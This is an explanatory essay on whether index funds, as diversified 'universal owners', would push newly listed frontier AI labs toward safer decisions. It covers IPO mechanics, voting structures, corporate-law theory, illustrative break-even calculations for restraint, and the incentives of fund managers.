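# Would stock market listings of frontier AI labs bring effective stewardship by universal owners?

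## Index funds, universal owners and the listing of AI labs

A universal owner is an investor so diversified that its returns depend more on the whole economy than on any one company. A pension fund with shares in several thousand companies is the usual example, and anyone with retirement savings in a broad index fund is a small one. If a chemical plant poisons a river, the plant's shareholders may still profit, but an investor who also owns shares in the fishery, the water company and their insurers pays for much of the damage.

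In 2026, frontier AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable general AI models (here OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI), began to sell shares to the public. xAI reached the market as part of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, and Anthropic followed five months later. Some people who fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe now apply this idea to the labs, hoping that index funds will press them to take fewer such risks once the funds own their shares. How reasonable that hope is depends a good deal on how shares get into funds, who votes them, and what the votes can decide.

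### How a lab's shares reach an index fund

A private company's shares belong to its founders, its employees and investors it has chosen. In an initial public offering, or IPO, the company sells shares to the public, and the shares then trade on a stock exchange. A US company first files a registration statement, often confidentially at first, with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal markets regulator. It then publishes a prospectus, which sets out its finances, its risks and the rights that come with the shares. Investment banks acting as underwriters collect orders, agree on a price with the company and sell the shares. The underwriters usually also have an option to buy more shares at the same price over the following weeks. The company receives the money from new shares but not from later trades between investors.

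An index is a published list of shares, with a rule for how much weight each one gets. The best known, the S&P 500, covers 500 of the biggest US companies. An index fund buys the shares in an index according to their weights, whatever its manager thinks of them. If a lab makes up 2% of the index, the fund puts 2% of its money into the lab.

Index funds have grown because they are cheap and usually outperform actively managed ones. Only 21% of actively managed US stock funds survived the decade to 2025 and beat their average index rival, according to Morningstar figures in ABC News' *You can ignore AI giants like SpaceX, but your 401(k) won't* (2026). Since 2024, investors have held more money in US index funds than in active ones.

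An index fund manager can't sell a company that looks reckless, as a stock picker can, without breaking the promise to match the index's return. If the fund drops a lab that makes up 2% of its index and the lab's shares then rise by half, the fund trails the index by a full percentage point that year, a serious failure for a product people buy to match the index. The manager also can't wait for a better price before buying. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, compares the funds to geese fattened for foie gras, since those that track the Nasdaq-100 had to buy SpaceX on 7 July and are due to buy Anthropic on 21 December, under a "fast entry" rule that admits very large new listings within weeks.

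People who favour shareholder pressure often see an index fund's inability to sell its stake in a company as a strength, because it gives the fund a strong reason to improve the company. But managers also know that the fund cannot threaten to sell.

### Who votes the shares

Shareholders of a US company vote about once a year. They elect directors, cast an advisory vote on executives' pay, confirm the auditor, and vote on proposals from other shareholders, most of which do not bind the company even when they pass. They also vote on mergers and changes to the charter. Shareholders have no vote on the release of an AI model, so they can influence it only through the directors or by persuasion.

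The person whose savings paid for the shares normally has no vote. The fund is the legal shareholder, and the company that manages the fund casts the votes. This manager charges a fee to invest money for asset owners, such as pension funds and individual savers. Three managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, run most US index fund money and cast most of the votes that come with it. Some big pension funds keep the vote on accounts that a manager runs for them alone. In recent years the three managers have also let some of their fund investors choose between voting policies, but the manager still decides how to vote when the investor doesn't choose.

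SpaceX's listing illustrates the gap between owning shares and making decisions about them. In May 2026, officials of public pension funds in California and New York wrote to SpaceX to complain about its governance, above all the power that Musk would hold through shares with extra votes. ABC News reported that the officials said they could become owners of SpaceX because they hold index funds. They had not decided to buy the shares, and they would not cast the votes for any they held through an ordinary pooled fund.

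Stewardship is what investors do to influence the companies they own, through voting, private talks with managers or directors, public pressure and shareholder proposals. The private talks are called engagement.

### Where the idea of a universal owner comes from

Robert Monks and Nell Minow, two American campaigners for shareholders' rights, brought the term "universal owner" into use in the 1990s with their textbook *Corporate Governance*. James Hawley and Andrew Williams developed it into a theory in *The Rise of Fiduciary Capitalism* (2000). They observed that pension and mutual funds had come to own a cross-section of the US economy. Such a fund does not benefit when one company profits at another's expense, since it owns both. Hawley and Williams concluded that these funds should care about pollution, and also about public matters like education and training, because companies in their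 portfolios share the benefits.

The theory depends on the difference between company-specific and market-wide risk. Spreading money over many companies protects an investor against the failure of any one of them, but not against a deep recession or a pandemic, which hits most holdings at once. Investors can only try to reduce a market-wide risk at its source. Supporters of the hopeful view count an AI catastrophe as a market-wide risk, with the labs as its source.

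Strictly, the universal owners are the asset owners, the clients whose money is invested, and they mostly do not vote. The term is also often applied to managers such as BlackRock and Vanguard, whose funds hold almost everything. But losses in those funds fall on the clients. The manager earns a fee, typically a small percentage of the money in its care, so its own stake in the health of the economy is a fraction of theirs.

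### The hopeful argument in five conditions

Put together, the case for expecting index funds to make the labs safer needs five things to be true.

1. Index funds come to own much of the lab. Most indexes weight a company by its free float, the shares that the public can trade, so a very valuable lab that has sold few shares may count for little.
2. The investors in those funds gain from lower catastrophic risk, even after subtracting whatever they lose when a more careful lab earns less.
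3. The managers who vote the shares have a reason to act on that gain, although most of it goes to their clients, and to the clients of rival managers.
4. The managers have the staff and the legal freedom to act. Staff matters because somebody has to judge whether a lab's safety plan is any good. As for the law, a holder of more than 5% of a US company may file a short form, Schedule 13G, on condition that it does not try to influence control. The big index managers rely on this passive investor status.
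5. Their votes or talks can change what the lab does. Many technology companies have multi-class shares, a structure in which some shares carry more votes, or different votes, than those sold to the public. If one person or group ends up with most of the votes for directors, the exchanges treat the business as a controlled company and let it skip some rules on board independence. At Anthropic a single share held by the founders' company carries 50.1% of the general vote, and a separate trust elects four of the seven directors, as Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, sets out.

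The argument fails if any one of these conditions does not hold. Index funds could own a third of a lab, and their clients could gain enormously from caution, but this would make no difference if the manager's stewardship team had no view on AI or the founders could outvote everyone else. If each of the five conditions had an independent 80% chance of holding, the chance that all of them held would be about one in three. The 80% figure is made up, and the conditions are surely not independent, since a manager with a strong reason to act would presumably hire the staff. But the calculation shows that the whole argument can be unlikely even when each step is plausible.

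Most of the conditions can also be partly met. A manager with 4% of the votes might persuade a worried board to listen, while one with 15% might have no influence over a founder who holds a majority. Stewardship is effective only if the pressure that remains after all five steps is strong enough to change a decision.

### What would count as effective

For this question, stewardship by universal owners is effective if index owners make a lab's decision about risk more cautious than it would otherwise have been. For example, a lab might delay a release, make or keep a safety commitment, or gain or lose a director over its handling of risk.

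That rules out much of what researchers and fund managers usually count as success. Index owners may bring a company better returns, more independent directors or more reasonable executive pay without changing any release date. The pension officials' complaint about Musk's voting power is a borderline case, because a fairer share structure would make later pressure easier but would not by itself change any decision about AI.

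It is hard to show that index funds led a lab to make a safety decision it would not have made anyway, because labs make such decisions even when no index fund owns their shares. In September 2026, two months before Anthropic listed, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving independent evaluators permanent, employee-level access (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). Had he made the same promise in January 2027, somebody would probably have credited the new shareholders. Crediting index managers would require more specific evidence, such as a demand they made before the promise or a vote the board had reason to fear. That evidence is hard to find when managers engage privately, since outsiders rarely learn what they asked for. A lack of visible influence is therefore some evidence that there was none, but far from proof.

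Public shareholders might also push the other way, toward growth. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told *Fortune* that the company puts up with its complicated structure, in which a nonprofit controls the business, because it has to be able to take decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders". OpenAI had made a similar but vaguer point in June, when it said that some things it wanted to do were "likely easier as a private company" (quoted in O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). If most new shareholders want growth, universal owners have to outweigh that pressure before they can make a lab safer than it was as a private company.

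A listing may also affect safety in other ways. A prospectus must describe the company's risks, and shareholders can sue if it misleads them. These effects might be larger than any effect of index funds, but they would occur whoever owned the shares, so they are not evidence of stewardship by universal owners.

### Where the three labs stand

SpaceX began trading on the Nasdaq on 12 June 2026. It raised $75 billion at a valuation of $1.77 trillion, and the underwriters' option later brought the total to $86 billion, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever* (2026); Ma puts the sum at $85 billion. The shares rose 19% on the first day, valuing the company at $2.1 trillion. By 19 November its value had slipped to about $1.95 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Anyone who buys SpaceX shares for its AI lab also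 buys a rocket business, and votes on the company as a whole.

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. The evening before, the company priced 980 million shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026), which valued it at about $1.5 trillion. The underwriters then took up their full option on another 147 million, raising the offering to about $93.5 billion, the largest ever. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought a further $26.0 billion of shares at the same price in a private sale (Anthropic, 2026). Those shares belong to a separate class, which Zinner describes as having no vote on general matters. As a share of company value, SpaceX's offering put roughly 5% of the company into public hands, and Anthropic's put roughly 6%.

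Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 and closed the first day at $97.17. They dipped to $81.91 on 24 November and stood at $121.04 on 3 December, when news that the company would join the Nasdaq-100 lifted them by 8%, as Parekh records. Anthropic's ownership and charter can already be inspected, but two weeks of trading is too short for an annual meeting, so how index managers will vote its shares can only be inferred from other companies.

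OpenAI has not listed. It announced on 8 June that it had filed confidentially with the regulator but had not settled on a date; at the time investors valued it at $852 billion. In an interview on 11 September, Altman ruled out 2026, saying it would be ill-advised to go public with "everything happening with safety". Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation*, drawing on the *Financial Times*, reported on 2 December that OpenAI now expected to list in the first half of 2027, and linked the delay to Anthropic's flotation and to investors' doubts. Altman had ruled out 2026 two months before Anthropic's debut, so the debut cannot explain that decision. But Ma notes that OpenAI was leaning towards a delay as early as June, and that a leading consideration was the fall in SpaceX's shares after their initial jump. Safety and financial concerns may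 both have motivated the delay.

Whatever its reason for waiting to list, OpenAI will find it hard to stay private for long. It had an operating loss of about $13.5 billion in one quarter. It is now trying to raise $20 billion privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, having cut the round from $30 billion because too few investors were interested.

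## Theory: what a diversified owner gains from a safer AI lab

The hopeful argument holds only if index fund clients gain overall when a lab becomes more careful, even if the lab then earns less. Legal scholars have debated when this happens, mostly in the case of oil companies and banks. Much of their reasoning also applies to AI labs, though the numbers differ.

### Why market-wide risk matters most to a diversified owner

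*Systematic Stewardship* (Gordon, 2022) builds on the difference between company-specific and market-wide risk. Investors can diversify away company-specific risk at almost no cost, so they earn no extra expected return for bearing it.

An index fund therefore gains little from making one company better run. If Burger King improves its operations, it will mostly take customers from McDonald's, and the fund owns both. But a lower chance of a financial crisis helps nearly everything in the portfolio. So Gordon wants index managers to spend their limited stewardship effort on market-wide risks, and proposes climate change, financial instability and, more tentatively, social instability. An AI catastrophe that damaged the whole economy would also qualify, though Gordon does not list AI.

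*ESG and Asset Manager Capitalism* illustrates the difference with two imaginary investors. Una owns shares in two rival chains of hardware stores, Home Depot and Lowe's, while Constance owns only Home Depot. Constance wants Home Depot to beat Lowe's. Una cares about the chains' combined profits, so she would rather they didn't compete so hard that those profits fall. If the two chains were AI labs, Constance would want her lab to win the race, while Una would have reason to want the labs to race less. Una's interest can conflict with the public's, since customers usually gain from competition, but the two align where racing is also dangerous.

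*Controlling Externalities* (Dharmapala and Khanna, 2021) uses the term "cross-firm externality" for the danger that one company's conduct poses to others. Oil companies create one gradually and together, and no single company's emissions could set off a climate crisis. A very large bank can harm other companies on its own, as Lehman Brothers did when it failed in 2008. A frontier lab is more like the bank, because one badly controlled AI system might be enough to cause such harm.

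Gordon imagines a hedge fund that presses such a bank to take more risk for higher returns. An index manager should weigh the danger to the rest of its portfolio and may well side with the bank's more cautious management, even if the riskier plan would raise the bank's share price. The equivalent at an AI lab would be a vote against an investor who wanted the lab to drop a safety commitment and release models faster. Such a vote requires much less of an index manager than starting its own campaign would.

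Before the 2008 financial crisis, however, diversified investors put little pressure on banks to be cautious, even though they owned bank shares and, on this theory, had every reason to restrain them. Gordon recounts that an official British review led by David Walker later concluded that investors' failure to rein in excessive risk-taking had been one of the causes of the crisis.

### A worked example

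A diversified owner can gain from a restraint that lowers a lab's value if it also makes an AI catastrophe less likely. In an illustrative example, a fund has 0.1% of its money in a lab, and some restraint, such as a long delay to a new model, costs the lab 20% of its value. The fund therefore loses 20% of 0.1%, or 0.02% of its money. If an AI catastrophe would halve the market, the fund breaks even when the restraint lowers the chance of that catastrophe by 0.02 ÷ 50 = 0.0004, or one chance in 2,500.

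An owner breaks even on the restraint when the probability of catastrophe falls by their loss from the restraint divided by their loss in a catastrophe. Someone with all their wealth in the lab loses 20% of it from the restraint. If the lab's shares would halve along with the market in a catastrophe, this owner breaks even only if the probability falls by 40 percentage points, so it must have been at least 40% before the restraint. Founders and early employees are close to this position because they often have most of their wealth in one company.

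The thousandfold gap between 0.04 and 40 makes universal ownership so attractive in theory. The gap doesn't depend much on the owner's attitude to risk. The calculation above treats a 50% chance of losing $100 as exactly as bad as a certain loss of $50, whereas most savers would pay extra to avoid a very large loss. Logarithmic utility, a standard formula for such caution, counts every halving of wealth as equally bad, and using it lowers the fund's break-even from 0.04 to about 0.03 points.

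*Systemic Stewardship with Tradeoffs* (Kahan and Rock, 2023) describes and criticises a similar calculation that the law professor Madison Condon made with real companies. In her example, BlackRock forces ExxonMobil and Chevron to cut their emissions by 40%, and the shares of both fall by 20%. BlackRock's clients lose $6.3 billion on the two companies but avoid $9.7 billion in climate damage to their portfolios, so they gain $3.4 billion overall.

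In Condon's example, the benefit is about one and a half times the cost. In the AI example, a restraint that cut the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point would bring the fund 25 times what it cost, a ratio high enough to warrant some suspicion.

### One lab or the whole industry

In the example, the fund loses money only on the lab. But restraint serious enough to make a catastrophe less likely would probably lower the value of other companies too. Investors value chipmakers, cloud providers and data centre builders partly on the expectation that AI will keep growing fast.

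Suppose that AI-linked companies make up 35% of the index, and that the restraint takes 5% off their value. This costs the fund another 1.75%, or 1.77% in total, and raises the break-even to about 3.5 points, almost 90 times the earlier figure. Slower AI might also hurt the other companies in the index, which would get useful tools later. If they lost 1% of their value, the break-even would be 4.8 points.

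| Who loses from the restraint | Cost to the owner | Break-even if a catastrophe halves the market | Break-even if it wipes the market out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund: the lab loses 20% | 0.02% | 0.04 points | 0.02 points |
| Fund: AI-linked companies also lose 5% | 1.77% | 3.5 points | 1.8 points |
| Fund: the rest of the market also loses 1% | 2.42% | 4.8 points | 2.4 points |
| Owner with everything in the lab | 20% | 40 points | 20 points |

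With a threshold of 3.5 points, the owner's decision depends heavily on their estimate of AI risk. An investor who puts the chance of a market-halving catastrophe at 2% should oppose the restraint even if it would remove the danger entirely. One who puts it at 10% should support the restraint if it would remove more than about a third of the danger. Investors can't learn which estimate is right from owning the whole market.

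Which figure is closer to the truth, 0.04 or 3.5, depends mainly on whether the restraint slows one lab or the whole industry. If one lab slows down and its rivals take its customers, the chipmakers lose little, because the rivals buy the chips. The fund also recovers part of its loss on the lab through its shares in any listed rivals. But the rivals still build much the same systems, so the danger hardly falls. Slowing the whole industry could reduce the danger a lot, but it would cost the fund much more. The 0.04 figure looks good because it combines the cost of slowing one lab with the benefit of slowing all of them.

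Kahan and Rock raise the same problem against Condon. If ExxonMobil pumps less oil, other producers can profitably pump more. Likely candidates include state-owned companies such as Saudi Aramco and Sinopec, and the roughly 9,000 independent American companies that account for 83% of US oil. BlackRock's clients no longer gain once rivals undo more than 35% of the benefit of the cut. One study they cite estimates substitution at around 50%, and at that rate the clients would lose nearly $1.5 billion.

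Frontier AI has a handful of developers rather than thousands, so fewer companies could take a slower lab's place, but one would be enough. If the nearest rival is six months behind, a lab that stops for two years delays the arrival of a dangerous system by about six months. If the rival is also less careful, the danger may rise. *ESG and Asset Manager Capitalism* describes a similar problem in the oil industry, where large companies under pressure from investors sold their dirtiest fields to private firms like Hilcorp Energy, which kept them running.

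The small stake gives the AI case one advantage over Condon's. If rivals undo nine-tenths of what one lab's restraint achieves, the break-even rises tenfold, but only from 0.04 to 0.4 points. An owner who takes AI risk seriously might still accept that. The case for restraining a single lab fails completely only if rivals undo all of the benefit or more.

Tallarita (2023), in *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy*, doubts that index owners could press every company in the energy industry at once. Tallarita looked at 253 coal, oil and gas companies in a broad global index. About two-thirds of their combined market value was in companies where an insider held more than 5% of the shares. Outside the United States, Canada and Britain, 94% was in companies where an insider held more than 20%. Such insiders usually have much of their wealth in the company, so they reason like Constance, and they have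 the votes to resist Una. Index owners face the same difficulty in AI. OpenAI is not listed, Musk has extra votes at SpaceX, and index managers in New York have little influence over developers in China. Shareholder pressure alone seems very unlikely to slow the whole industry.

### Safety measures that rivals cannot exploit

Some safety measures cost a lab money without giving its rivals an opening. Kahan and Rock give the deliberately trivial example of ExxonMobil putting energy-efficient windows in its offices. If the windows don't pay for themselves, the company earns slightly less, but no competitor responds by burning more fuel.

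A lab's equivalent might be better protection against the theft of its models, or a bigger team to look for dangerous behaviour. Other labs would not weaken their own security because this one had improved. If such a measure cost the lab 1% of its value, the fund would break even if it cut the chance of catastrophe by 0.002 percentage points, or one in 50,000. For measures like these, the fund's interest in safety is about as strong as in the simple example.

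Kahan and Rock accept that universal owners have a clear interest in measures that barely affect a company's profits, but they expect such measures to achieve little, because cutting emissions seriously is expensive. That may be too pessimistic for AI, where inexpensive measures could prevent the theft of a model or catch a warning sign that would otherwise be missed, and either failure could lead to catastrophe. In practice, though, cheap measures are hard to separate from expensive ones. A larger testing team costs little until it finds a problem, and then the lab has to choose between accepting a delay and taking a risk.

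The obvious way to slow every lab together is a law. It would deal with the problem of domestic rivals, though foreign ones might remain, and it would cost the fund something like the higher prices in the table. Gordon thinks index managers should support regulation of market-wide risks where it helps their clients, preferably through a trade association. Rose (2024), in *A Hard Look at Portfolio-Focused Stewardship*, is more doubtful that pressure on individual companies would leave diversified investors better off after accounting for real-world frictions, and points to other tools they have for dealing with the harm one holding does to another. Tallarita worries that people who trust index funds to solve a problem may be less willing to support costly laws against it. If legislators came to believe that shareholders were managing AI risk, the hopeful view could do some harm even if no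 index manager acted on it.

### Harm that does not show in the portfolio

So far the example has measured a catastrophe by its effect on share prices, which leaves out most of what people fear about AI, including harm to people who own no shares. Tallarita points out that index funds gain from the profits of large listed companies, and that protecting those profits may not help small firms and households. The funds are also far more exposed to some countries than to others. India, Africa, the Middle East and Latin America have 52% of the world's people and 15% of its output, but provide only 8% of the revenues of the companies in BlackRock's thirty largest exchange-traded funds. If somebody used AI to start an epidemic that mainly killed people in poor countries, the loss to these funds could be small compared with the loss of life.

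A portfolio can even gain from harm. If AI let companies replace much of their staff, profits might rise while wages fell, and a fund that owned all the companies would be better off, though many of its clients might not be. Gordon concedes that a fund's clients have interests apart from their portfolios, and for most workers a job is worth more than a retirement account.

Gordon replies that a market-wide crash does its damage through the real economy, so an investor who helps prevent one also protects workers and consumers who own no shares. This argument is convincing for a disaster that would halve the market. It does not apply to harms that leave profits intact, which a universal owner has no financial reason to prevent.

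An investor cannot lose more than the whole portfolio, so human extinction counts in the table for exactly twice as much as a halved stock market. The break-even for restraint across AI-linked companies therefore falls only from 3.5 to 1.8 points. The calculation leaves out the deaths of people who own nothing and the lives of people not yet born.

The wish to survive gives a universal owner no more reason for caution than anyone else has. The clients of index funds would give up a great deal of money to avoid dying, but so would the founder of a lab or an investor with everything in its shares. Diversification makes the most difference for disasters that the lab's main owners could expect to survive, perhaps even with their fortunes intact, while the rest of the market suffered losses.

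Another of Tallarita's objections, about discounting, is much weaker for AI than for climate change. Investors give less weight to money the further off it is, and Tallarita thinks they discount it at close to 7% a year, against 1% to 3% for most experts on climate damage. A fund that owned 1% of the world economy would pay $809 million in 2023 for a market-wide benefit of $1 trillion in 2150 if it discounted at 2%, but only about $2 million at 7%. For a catastrophe ten years away, a 7% rate removes about half of the weight and a 2% rate about a fifth, so people who expect dangerous AI soon can mostly ignore this objection.

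Index investors also differ in their interests. Tallarita looked at the three largest managers' index funds, took the twenty with the biggest holdings in ExxonMobil, and estimated that many of them would lose from a climate measure that hurt oil companies but helped the market as a whole. Technology funds would be in a similar position if AI labs slowed down. If a fund had 90% of its money in AI-linked companies, again an illustrative figure, it would lose 4.5% from a 5% fall in their value. To break even, it would need the chance of catastrophe to fall by 9 percentage points, compared with 3.5 for the broad fund. The same manager may run both funds, and it owes a duty to the clients of each. Kahan and Rock expect this conflict to stop managers from openly sacrificing one company for the good of the rest.

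### What directors may do for a diversified owner

Owners who would gain from restraint must get it through the lab's directors, who owe their duties to the lab. Kahan and Rock describe American corporate law as having a "single firm focus". In a 1980s case, the board of Revlon, a cosmetics company, accepted a takeover bid partly because the bidder promised to support the price of some notes that Revlon had issued. Most of Revlon's shareholders had swapped shares for those notes about a month earlier, so they stood to gain from the promise, but the Delaware Supreme Court gave that benefit no weight. Kahan and Rock infer that directors may not count what shareholders gain from their other investments.

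Shareholders themselves have more freedom, because Delaware law generally lets them vote in their own interest. An index manager could therefore vote for a director because a slower lab would be good for the rest of its portfolio. But once elected, the director could not slow the lab down for that reason unless the company's charter allowed it.

Gordon doesn't think this is a serious obstacle. Courts seldom second-guess a business decision that directors made in good faith, and large investors already apply the same governance rules to every company they own, even though they know that some would do better with different rules. Kahan and Rock expect universal owners to present their requests as good for the company. They expect this to achieve little, because a serious cut in emissions plainly isn't good for an oil company.

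A lab's directors could make that argument more honestly, because a catastrophe that began with their own model would probably ruin the company, whereas ExxonMobil's emissions do not ruin ExxonMobil. But they could justify only limited caution this way. If a catastrophe would leave the lab worthless, a safety measure that costs 1% of the lab's value is financially worthwhile only if it cuts the chance of catastrophe by at least one percentage point, and a delay that costs 20% must cut it by at least 20 points.

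## Theory and calculation: what the fund manager gains from acting

An AI catastrophe would harm the people whose savings are in index funds, but the managers of those funds vote the shares. Economists call this an agency problem, in which one person acts for another but has different incentives. The usual example is a chief executive who spends shareholders' money on perks. In *The Agency Problems of Institutional Investors*, Bebchuk, Cohen and Hirst (2017) argue that fund managers have the same kind of problem with the people whose money they invest.

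A manager pays the full cost of stewardship and receives very little of the benefit. In one example, an index manager holds $1 billion of a company's shares, and stewardship would raise the value of that holding by 0.1%, or $1 million. Somebody investing their own money would spend up to $1 million on it. US stock index funds charged an average of 0.12% a year at the end of 2015, and a manager who keeps that share of the gain would spend no more than $1,200.

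That limit looks too low, because a lasting rise in the shares increases the manager's fees every year. Bebchuk and Hirst (2019), in *Index Funds and the Future of Corporate Governance*, rework the example with a fee of 0.1%. The manager earns an extra $1,000 a year, worth $10,000 today if it lasts indefinitely and the manager discounts it at 10% a year. Kahan and Rock had objected that the argument counted only one year's fees. Bebchuk and Hirst reply that they had always defined the manager's share by the present value of all later fees, although the 2017 example does use only one year's fee. Even with the correction, the manager receives 1% of the gain, and $10,000 covers a small part of the cost of employing one person for a year.

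### The fee on a lower chance of catastrophe

The same reasoning applies to a market-wide risk. Suppose a manager looks after $10 trillion in shares, charges 0.05% a year, and could cut the chance of a catastrophe that would halve the market by 0.1 percentage points. That reduction is worth 0.001 × 50% × $10 trillion, or $5 billion, to the manager's investors. The manager's fee on $5 billion is $2.5 million a year. Discounted at 10%, those fees are worth $25 million today, so the manager keeps half a cent of every dollar it saves its investors.

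A stewardship team could do a lot with $25 million, but it couldn't guarantee a reduction in the risk. The lab's board might refuse its requests or agree to a measure that turns out not to matter.

| Chance that the effort succeeds | Expected gain to investors | Expected extra fees per year | Value of those fees today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $5 billion | $2.5 million | $25 million |
| 10% | $500 million | $250,000 | $2.5 million |
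| 1% | $50 million | $25,000 | $250,000 |
| 0.1% | $5 million | $2,500 | $25,000 |

Whether any of these sums justifies acting depends on what the manager has to do. *The Economics of Investor Engagement* (Heath, Macciocchi and Ringgenberg, 2026) estimates that engaging with a company for a year costs about $10,000 on average, based on staff numbers, salaries and a conversation with one manager. The manager would break even on talks with a lab if they had a 1 in 2,500 chance of achieving the cut. *Institutional Investors and Corporate Governance* (Lewellen and Lewellen, 2022) cites Gantchev's estimate that a public campaign ending in a contested election for board seats costs about $10.7 million. To break even on that, the manager would need a 43% chance of success, while its investors would need only about 0.2%. If the real chance were 10%, the investors' expected gain would be almost fifty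 times the cost of the campaign, but the manager would still expect to lose money.

So the fee gives this manager a reason to hold meetings with a lab, but a much weaker reason to confront it. The fee also discourages expensive research, because a meeting about a lab's safety measures can't be of much use until someone has found out whether they work, and a specialist costs far more than $10,000.

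However, the small fee does not explain why a manager would vote the wrong way. Because the fee is a fixed percentage, the manager gains when its investors gain and loses when they lose. The restraint in the earlier example took 20% off the value of a lab that made up 0.1% of the portfolio. It would cost the investors $2 billion and the manager $1 million a year, but it would bring the investors $5 billion and the manager $2.5 million a year, so both would come out ahead. If the restraint also took 5% off the value of all AI-linked companies, both would lose heavily, since a cut of 0.1 points is far below the 3.5 points needed to break even. Casting a vote costs almost nothing, so a manager that thought only about its fees would vote for whatever benefited its investors' portfolios.

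This account applies less well to Vanguard than to BlackRock or State Street. Vanguard is owned by its own funds and appears to set its fees so low that it makes no profit. Bebchuk and Hirst assume that its leaders instead want the business to grow, which would lead to much the same behaviour. That assumption is plausible, but a manager without outside shareholders might have more freedom to spend money on reducing a risk its investors cared about.

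### Rivals who gain without paying

If BlackRock made a company more valuable, Vanguard's funds tracking the same index would rise by as much. Bebchuk and colleagues point out that an index manager therefore can't win clients by being a better steward. It also can't easily charge for the work, because savers could move to a rival that offered the same portfolio, and the same benefit from the stewardship, for less.

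The manager in the example could spend $100 million a year on a team for AI risk, which would be enormous by industry standards, and cover the cost by raising its fee by 0.001%. Someone with $100,000 in the fund would pay an extra dollar a year. One year of that spending would be worthwhile for investors as a group if it gave them better than a 2% chance of the 0.1-point cut. But investors in rival funds would get the same protection without paying. Few savers would move their money over a dollar, but a pension fund with $50 billion under management would pay an extra $500,000 a year and might well question the increase.

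One remedy would be to let the fund pay for the stewardship team. Bebchuk and colleagues wrote in 2017 that the rules for US mutual funds stopped managers from charging their staff costs to the portfolio. Bebchuk and Hirst suggest considering a change to these rules. The manager would then no longer save money by keeping the team small, but its fund would still look more expensive than a rival's.

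Free riding is worse for a market-wide risk than for an ordinary improvement at one company, because the benefit also reaches people who don't own the company. If the manager's investors held a tenth of all the world's shares, shareholders everywhere would gain $50 billion from the cut in risk, and the manager would keep 1/2,000 of that gain. But only three managers cast most index fund votes. Unlike a small shareholder, who can hope that somebody else will do the work, each of them can be fairly sure that no other large index investor will act if all three do nothing.

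### What it costs to oppose a company

Voting costs a fund manager little, but voting against a company's executives can lose it business. In the notation of Bebchuk and colleagues, a manager keeps, through its fees, a fraction α of any gain to its investors, so it will side with the executives whenever opposing them would cost it more than α times what its investors stand to gain. The lower the fee, the smaller the cost needed to change its vote.

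Much of that cost comes from workplace retirement plans, known in the US as 401(k)s. Companies choose who runs these plans, and index managers compete for the contracts. Bebchuk and colleagues cite work by Cvijanović, Dasgupta and Zachariadis, who found that these contracts brought in an average of 14% of fund managers' revenue, and that fund managers with business ties to a company were more likely to support its executives in close votes. Bebchuk and colleagues doubt that managers can do many such favours for individual companies, since they vote by published policies. They worry more that managers write those policies to please executives in general.

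In the illustration, a $1 billion retirement plan pays the manager $500,000 a year. Losing that client would cancel out the manager's gain from a 20% chance of achieving the cut in catastrophic risk. The labs probably employ too few people to be important retirement clients, but other large employers would notice if a manager began voting out directors over matters it had previously left to the board.

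A manager with more than 5% of a company would also lose its passive investor status if it nominated directors or campaigned for board seats. It would then have to make longer and more frequent disclosures covering its many funds, at its own expense. The more votes the big managers control, the more likely a confrontation is to provoke politicians to restrict them. Bebchuk and Hirst treat fear of this backlash as an important reason why the big managers defer to company management.

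Backlash is especially costly because it threatens all of a manager's income, while successful stewardship adds only a little. If opposing a lab carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of a political reaction that cost the manager a tenth of its revenue, the expected loss would be $500,000 a year, as much as the retirement plan. These probabilities are invented, but a manager doesn't have to be very fearful or cynical for the private costs to exceed its share of the benefit.

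Bebchuk and Hirst think that index funds supervise companies far better than scattered individuals would. They do not claim that companies would be better run if individuals held the shares directly, or if stock pickers held them. They object that index funds do much less than their investors would want. They accept that a sense of duty, or the wish to look responsible, sometimes leads fund managers to do more than their fees would justify.

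### What managers earn when a company does better

Lewellen and Lewellen measured the incentive that Bebchuk and his co-authors had illustrated with round numbers. They used large investors' quarterly disclosures of their US shareholdings from 1980 to 2017 to calculate how much more each investor would earn in yearly fees if one of its holdings rose 1% in value.

Part of the increase is direct, because the percentage fee brings in more money when the holding is worth more. The rest comes from new clients, since a manager whose holdings do better than its rivals' attracts money. Lewellen and Lewellen estimated this effect from past returns and found that a return one percentage point higher in a quarter was followed by new money equal to 1.39% of the manager's assets over the next three years. They could not see what each manager charged, so they estimated fees from mutual fund data. Their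 estimates for 2017 were 0.11% for five managers with large index businesses (BlackRock, Vanguard, State Street, Schwab and Dimensional) and 0.36% for other large managers.

In 2017, a 1% rise in the value of a holding earned the fund manager an extra $129,000 a year on average, with larger investors given more weight. The gain ranged from $19,600 for holdings in small companies to $307,600 for those in large ones. For the five index-heavy managers, it was $133,000.

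This is far more than the $1,000 a year in Bebchuk and Hirst's example, but nearly all of the difference comes from larger inputs. Lewellen and Lewellen consider a 1% rise, compared with Bebchuk and Hirst's 0.1%, and their figure for the index managers implies a typical holding, weighted by size, of around $10 billion, compared with the $1 billion Bebchuk and Hirst assume. The two calculations agree on the fraction of the gain a manager keeps but differ in emphasis, because even a tiny fraction of a very large gain can pay for some work.

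Other large managers had more to gain than the indexers, even though they held less. In the data for 2015 to 2017, the ten largest of them averaged $398 billion in US shares, compared with $881 billion for the index group, but a 1% rise in the value of a holding earned them $184,400 a year, compared with $114,000. This was mainly because they charged fees of 0.38%, while the index group charged 0.15%. At a fee of 0.5%, the index managers would have gained $384,100. The other managers also put more of their money into their chosen companies than competitors did, so a rise in one of those shares improved their relative performance and brought in clients. Index funds get very little of this benefit because they hold roughly what everyone else holds.

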